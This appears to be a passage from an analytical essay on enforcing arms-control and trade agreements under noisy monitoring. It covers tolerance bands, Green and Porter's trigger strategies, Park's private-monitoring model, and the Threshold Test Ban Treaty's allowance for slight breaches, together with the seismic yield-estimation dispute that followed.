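In the approach of Bendor and colleagues, chance alters the payoffs, so each player must infer the other's action from its own results. Evans and Sesmero (2021), in *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Correlated Noisy Payoffs*, explain when this is possible. Suppose chance adds or subtracts up to 2 points each year, and a complying state gets between 1 and 5 if its rival complies and between −2 and 2 if the rival cheats. A result of 1.5 could then come from an unlucky year with a complying rival or a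 lucky year with a cheating one. If chance moved the payoffs by less than 1.5 points, the ranges would not overlap and the state could always tell whether its rival had cheated. Noise is therefore harmless when it is small compared with the damage from a breach, but a state that can choose the size of its breach will keep it small enough to be mistaken for bad luck.

Evans and Sesmero then ran a laboratory experiment that varied how closely the two players' luck was correlated. A closer correlation made it easier for each player to infer what the other had done. Better inference helped pairs who began by cooperating but hurt pairs who began by defecting, because it revealed the defection sooner, and it did not raise cooperation on average. Better treaty monitoring may likewise help most when the parties already intend to comply.

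The experiment of Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, comes closer to an arms race because its participants chose amounts. Each decided how many coins to give a programmed partner. One kind of partner gave back exactly as many coins as it had received, while another gave back one more. Noise occasionally reduced gifts below what people had intended. This lowered cooperation with the exact partner, but the extra coin overcame the effect. The generous partner in effect ignored the first missing coin and replied to the rest, as a state with a small margin of tolerance would. However, the stakes were much lower than in an arms race, and the programmed partner had no reason to fear exploitation.

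### How strict matching drifts upward

Under a numerical limit, measurement error acts as negative noise, because an overestimate of the other side's arsenal looks like a breach, while an underestimate looks like compliance and changes nothing. The illustrative model below, which does not come from any of these studies, shows how much harm this does when each state fully matches the other's excess.

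Two states each hold 100 units, the limit, and neither wants more. In every period each estimates the other's holdings with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 units. In the next period it exceeds the limit by as much as it saw the other exceed it:

own excess next period = the larger of 0 and (other's excess now + error)

In the first round, B underestimates A's holdings about half the time and does nothing. The other half of the time, B overestimates them by 4 units on average and builds to match, so B's average excess is 2 units. B does not cut its own holdings to 96 when it estimates A's at 96, so low estimates never offset high ones. A then responds to B's real excess plus a new error in its own estimate.

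After n periods the mean excess is about 2 × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n).

| Periods | Mean excess of each state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 17 |
| 100 | 37 |

After 25 periods, two states that never wanted to break the agreement each exceed it by 17 percent on average, and roughly one state in twelve exceeds it by more than 40 percent. The excess never stops growing, but it grows more slowly once a state is well above the limit, because errors in both directions then count and mostly cancel. As in Richardson's model, full matching is the borderline case in which nothing pulls the states back towards the limit.

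Consistent errors do more harm. If analysts on both sides always overcounted by 2 units, the error alone would add 2 units each period, or 50 after 25 periods. Real governments would presumably notice and talk long before that, and few would match an estimate unit for unit.

Downs and colleagues argue that if a state can learn of a move and answer it within a week, modelers should treat each week as a new game. Quick replies deter cheating but also speed up the drift, because each round of replies brings new errors. Two states that adjust their forces yearly reach an excess of 17 units in 25 years, while two that adjust monthly reach it in about two years.

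### A tolerance band and what it costs

If each state allows a tolerance band of 10 units above the limit, it retaliates only against the part of an observed excess beyond the band, so it answers an observed 113 with 3 units. The mean excess between the two innocent states then falls from 17 to about 0.045.

The band limits retaliation after both false alarms and real accidents. A state replies to an innocent one only if it overestimates the other's arms by more than 10 units, which happens about 2 percent of the time. That reply averages about 2 units, and the innocent state will almost always overlook it. If one state accidentally exceeds the limit by 20 units for a single period, the replies that follow average about 10 units, then 3, then less than 1. Under full matching they would stay near 20.

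The same leniency also benefits a cheat. Suppose A holds 110 units in every period regardless of how B responds. B replies only to readings above 110, so it builds 2 units on average and A keeps an advantage of 8. The table compares bands of different widths.

| Width of band | Mean excess of two innocent states after 25 periods | Average reply to a steady cheat at 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 10 |
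| 5 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 0.002 | 0.4 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few units of tolerance. A band of 5, one standard deviation of the measurement error, removes about 96 percent of the drift and still allows a response to more than half of a 10-unit breach. Widening the band from 5 to 10 cuts accidental excess by another half a unit but gives a cheat over 3 more units. If the band is meant to protect only against measurement error, a width of about one standard deviation seems better in this model. Governments that also want to allow for accidents by their own forces would need a wider band.

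A's average advantage from cheating can't exceed the width of the tolerance band, because B's average reply is at least A's excess minus that width. With a band of 10 units, if A exceeds the limit by 40, B replies with about 30 and A keeps an advantage of about 10. A could also lose this advantage, because B can exceed the limit too.

### Replying in part, or looking twice

A state can also be lenient by matching only part of the excess it observes. If two innocent states each match half, their mean excess settles at about 1.5 units. Alternatively, a state can wait for a second observation. If each state takes two independent readings per period, some time apart, and matches the smaller one only when both exceed the limit, the innocent pair's mean excess settles at about 1.2 units.

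| Rule | Mean excess of two innocent states after 25 periods | What a steady cheat keeps at 110 | What it keeps at 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match all of the excess | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore the first 10 units | 0.045 | 8 | 10 |
| Match half | 1.5 | 5 | 20 |
| Look twice, match the smaller reading | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The tolerance band deals best with frequent small errors. It is also the only one of these forms of leniency that makes a lasting overcount of a few units harmless, because the overcount stays within the margin every period. It handles large accidents poorly. If a state exceeds the limit by 60 units for one period, each reply is only 10 units smaller than the last, so half a dozen rounds of retaliation follow.

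Partial matching handles that accident better because each reply is half the size of the previous one, so the sequence runs 60, 30, 15, 8, 4. Neither state needs to know how accurate its sensors are, as it would to choose a sensible band. But partial matching does not cap the gains from cheating. A state that exceeds the limit by 40 keeps an advantage of 20, and one that exceeds it by 100 keeps 50. Partial matching is safest for weapons that a state cannot build in large numbers before the other side can change its policy.

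A second observation works best for mistakes that correct themselves, such as when troops leave their base without orders and return within days. If A exceeds the limit by 20 units but returns to it before B looks again, B responds with about 2 units, compared with 10 under either of the other forms of leniency. Looking twice also puts B at the smallest disadvantage against a steady cheat in this model. But if B's analysts make the same mistake both times, the drift is as bad as under full matching.

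Waiting before retaliating also gives a cheating state time. The extreme case is tit for two tats, which *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes as defecting only after the other side has defected twice in a row. With the payoffs 3, 5, 1 and 0, a state that cheats every second year against this rule never meets retaliation and averages 4 points instead of 3. A state can also escape retaliation if it can move an arsenal out and hide it again between two readings. A government that waits for confirmation therefore has to look again at times the other side cannot predict.

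States can combine these devices. If both take two independent readings and ignore the first 5 units of the smaller one, the innocent pair has a mean excess of about 0.04, as low as with a band of 10 alone. A cheat can then keep at most about 8 units instead of 10. This modest improvement requires twice as many observations.

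## When to retaliate and for how long

Under all the rules compared so far, each state responds to what it last saw, so one state's response prompts the other's next response. Another way to stop this cycle is to fix the length of the retaliation in advance. The parties cooperate until the evidence of a violation crosses a trigger threshold, the strength of evidence at which retaliation begins. They then suspend cooperation for a set number of periods, the punishment phase, and ignore each other's conduct during it. When it ends, both comply again, and neither retaliates for what the other did during the punishment phase.

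The rule comes from the economics of cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not its partners' output. The price falls when a member secretly overproduces, but also when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete freely for a fixed time, regardless of what happens to the price during that time, and then restrict output again.

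Green and Porter thought the American railways of the 1880s fitted this description. They worked through an example using figures close to Porter's estimates for the railway cartel, with a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm in any week and price wars that last ten weeks. A price war then breaks out about once a year, and the cartel spends a fifth of its time in price wars even though no member has cheated.

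Downs and Rocke applied the idea to trade agreements in their 1995 book *Optimal Imperfection?* Downs (1998) wrote in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that when the parties to a treaty cannot be sure whether a violation has occurred, a milder penalty than tit-for-tat's would help, but a heavier penalty with a higher trigger works better, and that the trigger should be higher when the information is worse.

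### Punishing a party that everyone knows is innocent

In Green and Porter's model, no firm cheats. The firms choose the trigger price and the length of the price war so that cheating is unprofitable, and they all know this. When the price falls below the trigger, they can therefore work out that weak demand was the cause, but they start the price war anyway. If they didn't, cheating would become profitable and the cartel would collapse. Once a firm expects the others to compete, it would only reduce its own profit by restricting output alone.

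Similarly, if a treaty deters cheating completely, every alarm is false. After an alarm, state B still suspends the agreement to keep its threat believable, even though it does not conclude that state A has cheated. A must accept the suspension, and both must return to compliance on the agreed date. A government would find this hard to explain to its parliament.

### What the agreement is worth

A short calculation shows how much the states lose from this. Suppose each state gets 0 points in a period without the agreement and c points in a period when both comply. The discount factor δ is the value today of one point received next period, so a δ of 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent. As before, α is the chance that an honest state sets off the alarm in a period, and β is the chance that a cheating one does. T is the number of periods for which the parties suspend cooperation,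 and V is the value today of an agreement in force.

A complying state gets c now. Next period it still has an agreement worth V if no alarm has sounded. If one has, it must wait T periods longer for the same agreement, which makes it worth only δ^T × V:

V = c + δ[(1 − α)V + αδ^T V]

Solving for V gives

V = c / (1 − δ + αδ(1 − δ^T))

Without noise, α is zero and V is c / (1 − δ). The extra term in the denominator represents the loss from false alarms, and it grows with their frequency and the length of the suspension.

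Now let g be what a state gains by cheating for one period. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm from α to β, and each alarm costs the state (1 − δ^T)V, the difference between having the agreement next period and having it T periods later. Cheating does not pay if

g ≤ δ(β − α)(1 − δ^T)V

Checking a single period of cheating is enough, because a state that cheats undetected faces the same choice again the next period.

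Suppose c = 1, g = 0.5 and δ = 0.95. Without noise, the agreement is worth 20 points. Suppose also that cheating shifts B's reading by 1.8 standard deviations, as an excess of nine launchers would if B's estimates had a standard deviation of five. If B sets the trigger threshold so that α is 5 percent, β is 56 percent. With a one-period suspension, a cheat loses 0.46 points on average, slightly less than the 0.5 it gains. A two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating, and the agreement is then worth 18.3 points. If the parties abandoned the agreement permanently at the first alarm, it would be worth only 10.3 points, because an alarm would come after twenty periods on average.

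| α | β | Shortest suspension that deters | V with that suspension | V if the first alarm ends the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 2 periods | 18.3 | 10.3 |
| 1% | 30% | 2 periods | 19.6 | 16.8 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 7 periods | 19.9 | 19.6 |

With the highest threshold, B detects only one violation in ten and responds with seven periods of suspension. This rule deters violations as well as the other two, and honest states lose almost no cooperation because a false alarm occurs only once in a thousand periods.

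### Why the model favours rare and long suspensions

Combining the two formulas shows where the advantage comes from. If the suspension is just long enough to deter cheating, then

(1 − δ)V = c − g / (β/α − 1)

The last term is the payoff an honest state loses to noise per period. It depends only on the temptation g and the ratio β/α, which is how many times likelier an alarm is when a state cheats than when it complies. As the ratio rises from about 11 at the lowest threshold in the table to 30 at the middle one and 100 at the highest, the loss falls from 0.049 points per period to 0.017 and then 0.005. (The values of V in the table are slightly lower than this formula gives, because suspensions there last a whole number of periods.) An extreme reading almost never comes from an honest state, so punishing only extreme readings means less punishment falls on honest states. The economist David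 Pearce gave the same reason in a 1992 passage that the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes. Punishing more signals but more mildly is usually less efficient, because it separates good behaviour from bad less well.

Frequent suspensions may do harm that the formula omits. In Chisik (2008), *Trade Disputes, Quality Choice, and Economic Integration*, firms choose the quality of their export products at the start of a trade agreement. If they expect many disputes, they choose lower quality and spend less on winning foreign customers, so the countries trade less even when no dispute is under way. Frequent false alarms would then lower c as well.

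The advantage of a higher threshold soon disappears, however. With an α of 1 in 10,000, β is under 3 percent, and the suspension must last about 65 periods to deter cheating. The agreement gains less than a tenth of a point. With an α of 1 in 100,000, even permanent abrogation would not deter cheating.

### Small violations and gross errors

The table assumes that every cheat exceeds the limit by the same amount. Suppose A exceeds it by half as much, gains half as much (0.25 points) and shifts B's reading by only 0.9 standard deviations. The rule with an α of 5 percent and a two-period suspension still deters this smaller violation, because it costs A 0.30 points on average. With an α of 0.1 percent, the violation sets off the alarm only 1.4 percent of the time and costs A less than 0.08 points on average, and even permanent abrogation would not deter it. The middle threshold works if the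 suspension lasts five periods instead of two, which leaves the agreement worth 19.2 points. Green and Porter's firms can overproduce by any amount, so the threat has to outweigh the gain from even a tiny excess. Green and Porter point out that a cartel may therefore be unable to sustain the output that maximizes its profits.

The table also assumes that B's errors follow a bell curve, on which very large errors are extremely rare. But analysts sometimes count the same depot twice or believe a forged document. Suppose that such an error sets off the alarm in 2 percent of periods, whatever the threshold and whatever A has done. The highest threshold then needs a suspension of eight periods and leaves the agreement worth 17.6 points, slightly less than the 17.7 points under the lowest threshold, which needs two periods. The middle threshold, with a suspension of three periods, is now the best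 at 18.5 points.

B can hardly tell from experience which of these situations it is in. If it makes one assessment a year, it would need centuries of records to distinguish an α of 0.1 percent from one of 2 percent, though it could roughly confirm an α of 5 percent within a few decades. This is a good reason to prefer a moderately high threshold to an extreme one, even though an extreme one does better in the model alone.

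### Whether the threat is credible

Green and Porter showed that no firm gains by abandoning a price war on its own. But all the firms could gain by agreeing to end it. In the example with an α of 0.1 percent, forgiving an alarm immediately would save each state 6 points, almost a third of what the agreement is worth to it. With an α of 5 percent and a two-period suspension, it would save each state 1.8 points. The longer the suspension, the more both governments want to cancel it, and if A expects B to agree to cancel, the threat no longer deters A. Rodney Ludema argued that the dispute procedure of the World Trade Organization (WTO) weakens punishments in trade in this way, by making governments talk before they retaliate.

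Political pressure can also push governments to retaliate too soon. Downs warns that leaders who wait for strong evidence risk being accused of ignoring violations. If they protect themselves by retaliating on weaker evidence, they will punish violations that never happened, and cooperation will break down more often than necessary. A leader may find a seven-year suspension after a probably false alarm as hard to defend as fifty quiet years of overlooking lesser alarms.

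Governments may also prefer weak penalties because they expect to break the rules themselves at some point. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, give the example of trade rules. Leaders know that in some future recession an industry will demand protection they cannot refuse, but they don't know when. They therefore set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to bear when they grant that protection. Governments might do the same in an arms treaty if they fear a sudden military emergency, though a rival's secret missiles are more dangerous than a tariff on steel.

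### Whether cooperation resumes

The model assumes that both sides return to compliance the moment the punishment phase ends. Firms can raise their prices again overnight, but states that have spent seven years outside a limit on launchers may have built new launchers, dismissed the inspectors and elected leaders who opposed the treaty. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, an experiment that tested Green and Porter's theory, found that permanent price wars described the data better than temporary ones, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption even in a simple market.

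Suppose each period of suspension carries a 10 percent chance that the parties lose the agreement for good. They would then never resume cooperation after 19 percent of two-period suspensions and 52 percent of seven-period ones. The rule with the long suspension still does better, because it so rarely leads to a suspension. The agreement is worth 19.8 points under that rule and 15.9 under the rule with an α of 5 percent. The risk of losing the agreement also helps to deter cheating, so the parties could shorten the suspension.

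That result depends on false alarms being as rare as B believes. If gross errors also occur in 2 percent of periods, the values fall to 15.6 for the highest threshold, 16.5 for the middle one and 14.8 for the lowest. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument against frequent suspensions than against long ones, but it makes overconfidence in one's sensors damaging.

A may also think it can hide its launchers from the sensors better than B supposes. If A puts its chance of setting off the alarm at 5 percent when B's experts put it at 10, A's expected loss from the seven-period suspension is only 0.28 points, and it will cheat although B considers the threat sufficient. The same mistake matters less at low alarm thresholds, because a 51 percent chance of setting off the alarm is nearly as risky for A as a 56 percent chance.

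### When each side sees only its own evidence

Green and Porter's rule requires a signal that everyone can see, such as a market price. Two governments that watch each other with their own satellites and spies have no such signal. *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Park 2009) studies what they can achieve without one. In its model, two countries have agreed to keep trade barriers low, but each can secretly protect its industries, for example through informal taxes and subsidies. Each country sees only a private and unreliable sign of this, such as unexpectedly poor trade results. If the sign is bad enough, the country raises an ordinary tariff, which the other can see, and the punishment phase begins.

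Since nobody else can check the evidence, each country must have a reason to report it honestly. The country that starts a trade war gains at first, because it taxes imports while the other's market is still open. Suppose it gains 0.5 points in the numbers used above. If the war always ended after that one period, the country would start one whether or not it had evidence. If the war always lasted a second period, the country would lose about 0.95 points, more than it had gained, and would never report a violation, whatever evidence it had. It reports honestly only if the expected loss equals the gain, which here requires a 53 percent chance of a second period. In Park's model, the countries use a public lottery to decide whether the trade war lasts one period longer. A suspension of seven periods would not work, because neither country would ever start it.

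Private evidence also makes a state's past cheating affect its choice today. This does not happen with a public signal, because both sides know whether an alarm has sounded. With private evidence, a state that cheated last year does not know whether the other has noticed, so it may already expect retaliation and have less reason to comply now. Park therefore had to check whole sequences of cheating instead of a single period. He found that the threat of retaliation can still restrain hidden barriers if countries' signals become more sensitive as hidden protection rises. But countries do better to keep protection above the lowest level that the threat could sustain.

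Park then added an impartial body, modelled on the WTO, that publicly announces its own opinion on whether a violation has occurred. This changes the result even if the body is no better informed than the two countries. The agreement no longer depends on either country reporting its own evidence truthfully, and the parties can make the punishment phase as long as they like. Retaliation can also fall on the accused country alone. In a one-sided trade war, part of what the accused loses goes to the other country, so a false alarm wastes less than it would in a war in which both suffer. Green and Porter's firms could not single out a culprit, because a low market price does not show who is to blame. Chisik likewise found that limited retaliation by the injured party alone gives better results than a two-sided tariff war, which he considers typical of regional trade pacts with weak dispute procedures.

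In Park's model, the best punishment is one-sided and as short as possible if the body seldom calls for punishment, and a permanent tariff war if it calls for punishment often. This reverses the pattern of the trigger model, in which frequent alarms went with short suspensions. Countries in Park's model can choose between one-sided and mutual punishment, and how far to lower their barriers in the first place, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Neither result yields a number of years that an arms control negotiator could write into a treaty.

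Park doubts that governments could manage without such a body just by telling each other what they have seen. If tariffs are the only punishment, an accusation matters only when the accuser is willing to impose them, and the accuser then faces the same temptation to misreport as before. Compensation payments could reward honesty, but countries rarely make them. Third countries have nothing to gain from lying, but they are reluctant to accuse a state whose violation does not affect them.

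Park calculates that an impartial body helps most when its signals are fairly accurate. The CTBTO provided public and impartial evidence in the dispute over the alleged Chinese test of June 2020, but its signal was too weak for the parties to have used it to decide whether to begin a suspension.

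## Allowances for small breaches written into agreements

Besides setting a trigger threshold for retaliation, negotiators can allow for accidents by agreeing in advance that certain small breaches will not count as violations. The best-documented example comes from the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to test nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

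### How the 150-kiloton limit got its exception

President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev were due to meet in Moscow in July 1974 and wanted something to sign. Edward Ifft, deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the delegation flew out for a few days of "technical discussions" and stayed five weeks, until there was a treaty. Bargaining inside the American government largely settled the treaty's yield limit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency wanted 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the secretary of defense would accept nothing lower.

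Scientists on both sides knew that nobody could predict the yield of a test exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* credits the Soviet Union with first raising the idea of a "mistakes" understanding, in the spring of 1974. Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, told the agencies concerned that the United States could accept "no more than two unintended and slight breaches of the threshold per year". The same memorandum rejected a Soviet proposal for a quota of tests between a lower and an upper threshold. A quota would have let each side plan a few larger tests, which the allowance for mistakes was not meant to permit.

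In October 1974, three months after the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was signed, the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Stoessel, obtained an oral understanding on accidental breaches of its yield limit. In the final version, both parties promised to make every effort to comply fully and recognised that yields are hard to predict. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, but they would be a cause for concern, and either party could ask for consultations about them.

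Fred Iklé, the director of the arms control agency, learned of the oral understanding only in 1976. Iklé (1976), in the memorandum *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, called it "too loose" and warned of serious difficulties in monitoring and of criticism in the Senate. He wanted considerably tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them. He may have been worried that the understanding did not quantify "slight", provide a test for "unintended" or specify what a third breach in the same year would mean.

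The White House gave Stoessel little of this. In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, Brent Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser, told him to confirm the existing terms with the Soviets and not to commit the United States to any permissible size of breach. The administration would tell the Senate about the understanding in public, and say it would review each breach carefully to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

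Scowcroft did not explain why he refused to name a size, but he probably feared that weapon designers would treat any figure as the new limit, as A's generals might treat the margin of five launchers. Leaving the size open avoids this, but then every breach leads to an argument about whether it was slight.

### What the allowance was worth to a tester

Scowcroft also decided that the United States would keep testing devices designed for yields of up to 150 kilotons. This policy produces many breaches, because a device's actual yield can exceed its design yield. Suppose, for illustration, that actual yields scatter around the design yield in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent. Half of the devices designed for exactly 150 kilotons would exceed the limit, so a state that tests ten of them in a year should expect five breaches. To reduce the expected number to two, it would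 have to design them for about 138 kilotons.

| Design yield (kilotons) | Expected breaches in ten tests | Chance of more than two breaches | Average size of a breach (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5 | 95% | 12 |
| 138 | 2 | 30% | 8 |
| 132 | 0.9 | 5% | 6 |
| 119 | 0.05 | almost none | 4 |

A state that averages two breaches a year will still exceed the allowance by chance, with three or more, in nearly one year out of three. To stay within the allowance in 19 years out of 20, it would have to design for about 132 kilotons. With no allowance, it would have to design for about 119 kilotons to be equally sure of avoiding any breach. In this example, the allowance therefore lets an honest tester design for about 13 kilotons more.

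*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, counted about ten Soviet tests out of more than 200 since 1974 whose yield could have exceeded the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method of estimation. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Since about half of the tests conducted exactly at the limit should produce estimates above it, ten high estimates suggest that each country conducted about twenty such tests in thirteen years, or fewer than two a year. An allowance of one or two breaches was about the right size for that, provided the excesses were as small as the study thought. The two governments argued throughout the 1980s about how large the excesses were.

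### Turning a tremor into a yield

Until 1988 neither side had instruments at the other's test site, so American analysts had to estimate Soviet yields from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. They began with the P wave, a pressure wave that travels through the body of the earth and usually arrives first. At each station they measured its largest amplitude, A, and the duration of one cycle, T, and calculated a magnitude:

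magnitude = log₁₀(A/T) + a correction for distance

They averaged this over many stations and converted the result into a yield, Y, with a second formula:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀ Y + a correction for the test site

The constants a and b came from explosions of known yield, mostly American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. Nevada is geologically young, and the hot, perhaps partly molten rock beneath it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits P waves well. An explosion there produces a bigger signal than an identical one in Nevada, so an analyst who uses the Nevada formula without a correction will overestimate its yield.

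The difference was roughly 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude, enough to change yield estimates substantially because the scale is logarithmic. The American government kept its constants secret, so this example assumes that b is 0.8, meaning that a tenfold increase in yield adds 0.8 to the magnitude. With a site difference of 0.35, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would look like one of about 410 kilotons. If analysts corrected for only half of the difference, the test would still look like about 250 kilotons.

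When the two governments began to observe the limit in 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty, the US Air Force reported Soviet tests well above the limit. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a site correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, they then recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

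That choice would be reasonable for a military planner who wants to know the most a rival may have learned from its tests. It is a bad basis for judging compliance because it makes compliant tests near the limit look like violations, so an analyst who wants to serve both purposes needs two estimates.

### The charge of "likely" violations

Throughout the 1980s the American government reported to Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty. In March 1987 the Reagan administration wrote that a number of Soviet tests constituted "a likely violation of legal obligations". Defence officials supported the charge by telling the Senate that their estimates were accurate only to within a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300.

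The Office of Technology Assessment found this misleading. An error of a factor of two means that 95 percent of readings fall between half and double the true yield, and most fall much closer. A 300-kiloton test has less than a 1 in 40 chance of reading 150 or less, and the chance that two such tests would both do so is about 1 in 1,600. The same scatter can make a compliant state appear to be in violation. If it conducted twenty tests at exactly 150 kilotons, the chance of at least one reading 225 or more would be 92 percent.

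The office concluded that the Soviet tests formed a pattern consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. It reproduced calculations by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986. With a site correction of 0.35, the estimates from P waves ran from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. Including surface waves, which lose less energy under Nevada, lowered the highest estimate to 161 and the average to 150. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) wrote that ignoring the geological differences had led to the overestimates and to incorrect claims of Soviet cheating.

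Critics of the treaty distrusted the correction. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argued that the Carter administration adopted it to avoid confronting Moscow, and that it reclassified tests of about 300 kilotons as compliant. Within a year, it said, the Soviets were testing at levels that again appeared to be twice the limit. The largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan did become bigger about two years after the treaty was signed.

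Evidence for the correction predated the treaty, though the suspicion was understandable because the correction arrived when it was diplomatically convenient. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in the Aleutian Islands of Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity, which were independent of Soviet tests, also pointed to unusually hot rock under the western United States. The Office of Technology Assessment mentioned that the bigger explosions in Kazakhstan might have come from the Soviets moving their largest tests there from their Arctic site. It added that a government with something to hide would hardly have invited the Americans to calibrate the Kazakh site, since calibration would also sharpen the estimates of past tests.

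In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear test at the other's site. The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, which estimates the yield from the speed at which the shock wave crushes a cable in a hole drilled next to the bomb. The Reagan administration had presented it as much more reliable than seismology. At the joint test in Nevada in August, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, according to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, and the American negotiator said the yield was clearly below 150. Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140 kilotons, according to the news agency TASS.

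Both readings were within the error that the Americans claimed for CORRTEX, so the test was probably legal. The same allowance for error would have cleared most of the Soviet tests on the American list. A Soviet journal article then published the yields of many past explosions. A seismic station in Norway had recorded four of them well, and its measurements were within 30 percent of the Soviet figures. This is a small sample, and the figures are the Soviets' own. But when the article appeared, Moscow was also willing to let the United States release further data, which Washington declined to do.

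In 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and wrote only that past evidence had suggested that some tests exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. Ifft, writing about two decades later, reports that experts eventually accepted the lower British estimates of Soviet yields as more accurate than the American ones. As far as he knows, nobody outside Russia can say whether the Soviets ever exceeded 150 kilotons, by accident or on purpose, and it is unclear how often the Americans did. The later evidence therefore undermines the charge of systematic cheating but doesn't prove that every test was legal.

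### Why the allowance did not prevent the quarrel

The understanding excused tests that accidentally exceeded the limit, but the dispute of the 1980s was about errors in estimating yields. A clause about "slight" breaches could not resolve a disagreement in which one government estimated 250 kilotons and the other had measured 150.

The American promise to look for a pattern made this worse. Random errors differ from test to test and tend to cancel out, so a run of high readings normally points to a deliberate policy. But a wrong site correction raises every reading by the same proportion, so an honest state that tests repeatedly near the limit looks like a persistent violator.

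The negotiators had foreseen the difficulty, so the treaty required the parties to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests for calibration, but only after ratification. They did not exchange the data until June 1988, more than twelve years after they began to observe the limit. Meanwhile, senators hesitated to approve the treaty because nobody could measure Soviet yields well enough, although approval would have brought the calibration data. Critics replied, fairly, that the Soviets could falsify the figures because the original treaty had no independent check on them.

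New rules under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990 let each side measure any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons from a hole drilled nearby, and inspect the site of any test planned above 35 kilotons. The Soviets monitored only two American explosions before the United States stopped testing in 1992, and the Americans never had the chance to monitor a Soviet one. The treaty still binds both countries. The Congressional Research Service (2025) lists it among current limits on American testing, and a 2020 State Department report, quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), raised concerns about whether Russia was meeting its duty to give notice of tests.

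### Excesses that a state can undo

A state that exceeds a limit on nuclear tests keeps whatever its scientists learned, even if the breach was an accident. Exceeding a limit on stocks is easier to correct. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped its stock of heavy water, which some reactors need and which can help a state produce plutonium, at 130 tonnes. Iran slightly exceeded the cap twice in 2016, and both times it corrected the excess by exporting heavy water.

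For a breach of this kind, the other parties have less need to establish intent. They can ask for the surplus to leave the country, and a government that made a mistake loses little by agreeing. Repetition matters more than intent. A producer that keeps its stock just under the limit will sometimes exceed it, for the same reason that a tester who designs for 150 kilotons will, and both can fix this by aiming lower. Requiring only correction also leaves a small incentive to cheat, because a state can use the surplus until someone notices. Having a few extra tonnes of heavy water for a few weeks is worth little, but having twenty extra missiles for a few weeks in a crisis could be worth a great deal.

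### Free allowances and paid ones

Many trade agreements contain an escape clause, which lets a member suspend its obligations for a time when a recession leaves its government unable to refuse an industry's demand for protection. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled such clauses in a repeated game where neither country knows how much political pressure it will face in the next period. In their model, a country that uses the clause accepts a penalty that the parties agreed on in advance.

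The penalty for using an escape clause has to fall within a range, as the payoffs from the launcher agreement illustrate. Exceeding the limit for a year normally gives state A 2 points and takes 3 from state B. Suppose an emergency raises A's gain to 8 in one year out of ten. If the penalty is 1 point, A accepts it every year and the limit has no effect. If the penalty is 10, A never uses the clause, and in an emergency it has to choose between serious harm and openly breaking the agreement. With any penalty between 2 and 8, A uses the clause only in emergencies. If the penalty is 3 points, given to B, A still gains 5 points in an emergency year and B loses nothing.

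Rosendorff and Milner conclude that agreements last longer and are easier to reach if they include an escape clause with a well-chosen penalty for using it, since governments know they are not locked in. The institution that runs the agreement only has to verify that a country using the clause has borne the penalty, not force it to do so. The others can then see that the country intends to return to compliance.

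A penalty for using an escape clause does not limit protection if governments can protect their industries another way with a smaller penalty. Between 1975 and 1990, according to figures that Rosendorff and Milner cite, industries started 92 cases under the escape clause in US trade law, and 13 of them obtained relief. Governments around the world had meanwhile used the rules against "dumping" goods at unfairly low prices more than two thousand times since 1970. The two counts cover different countries and periods, so they prove little by themselves.

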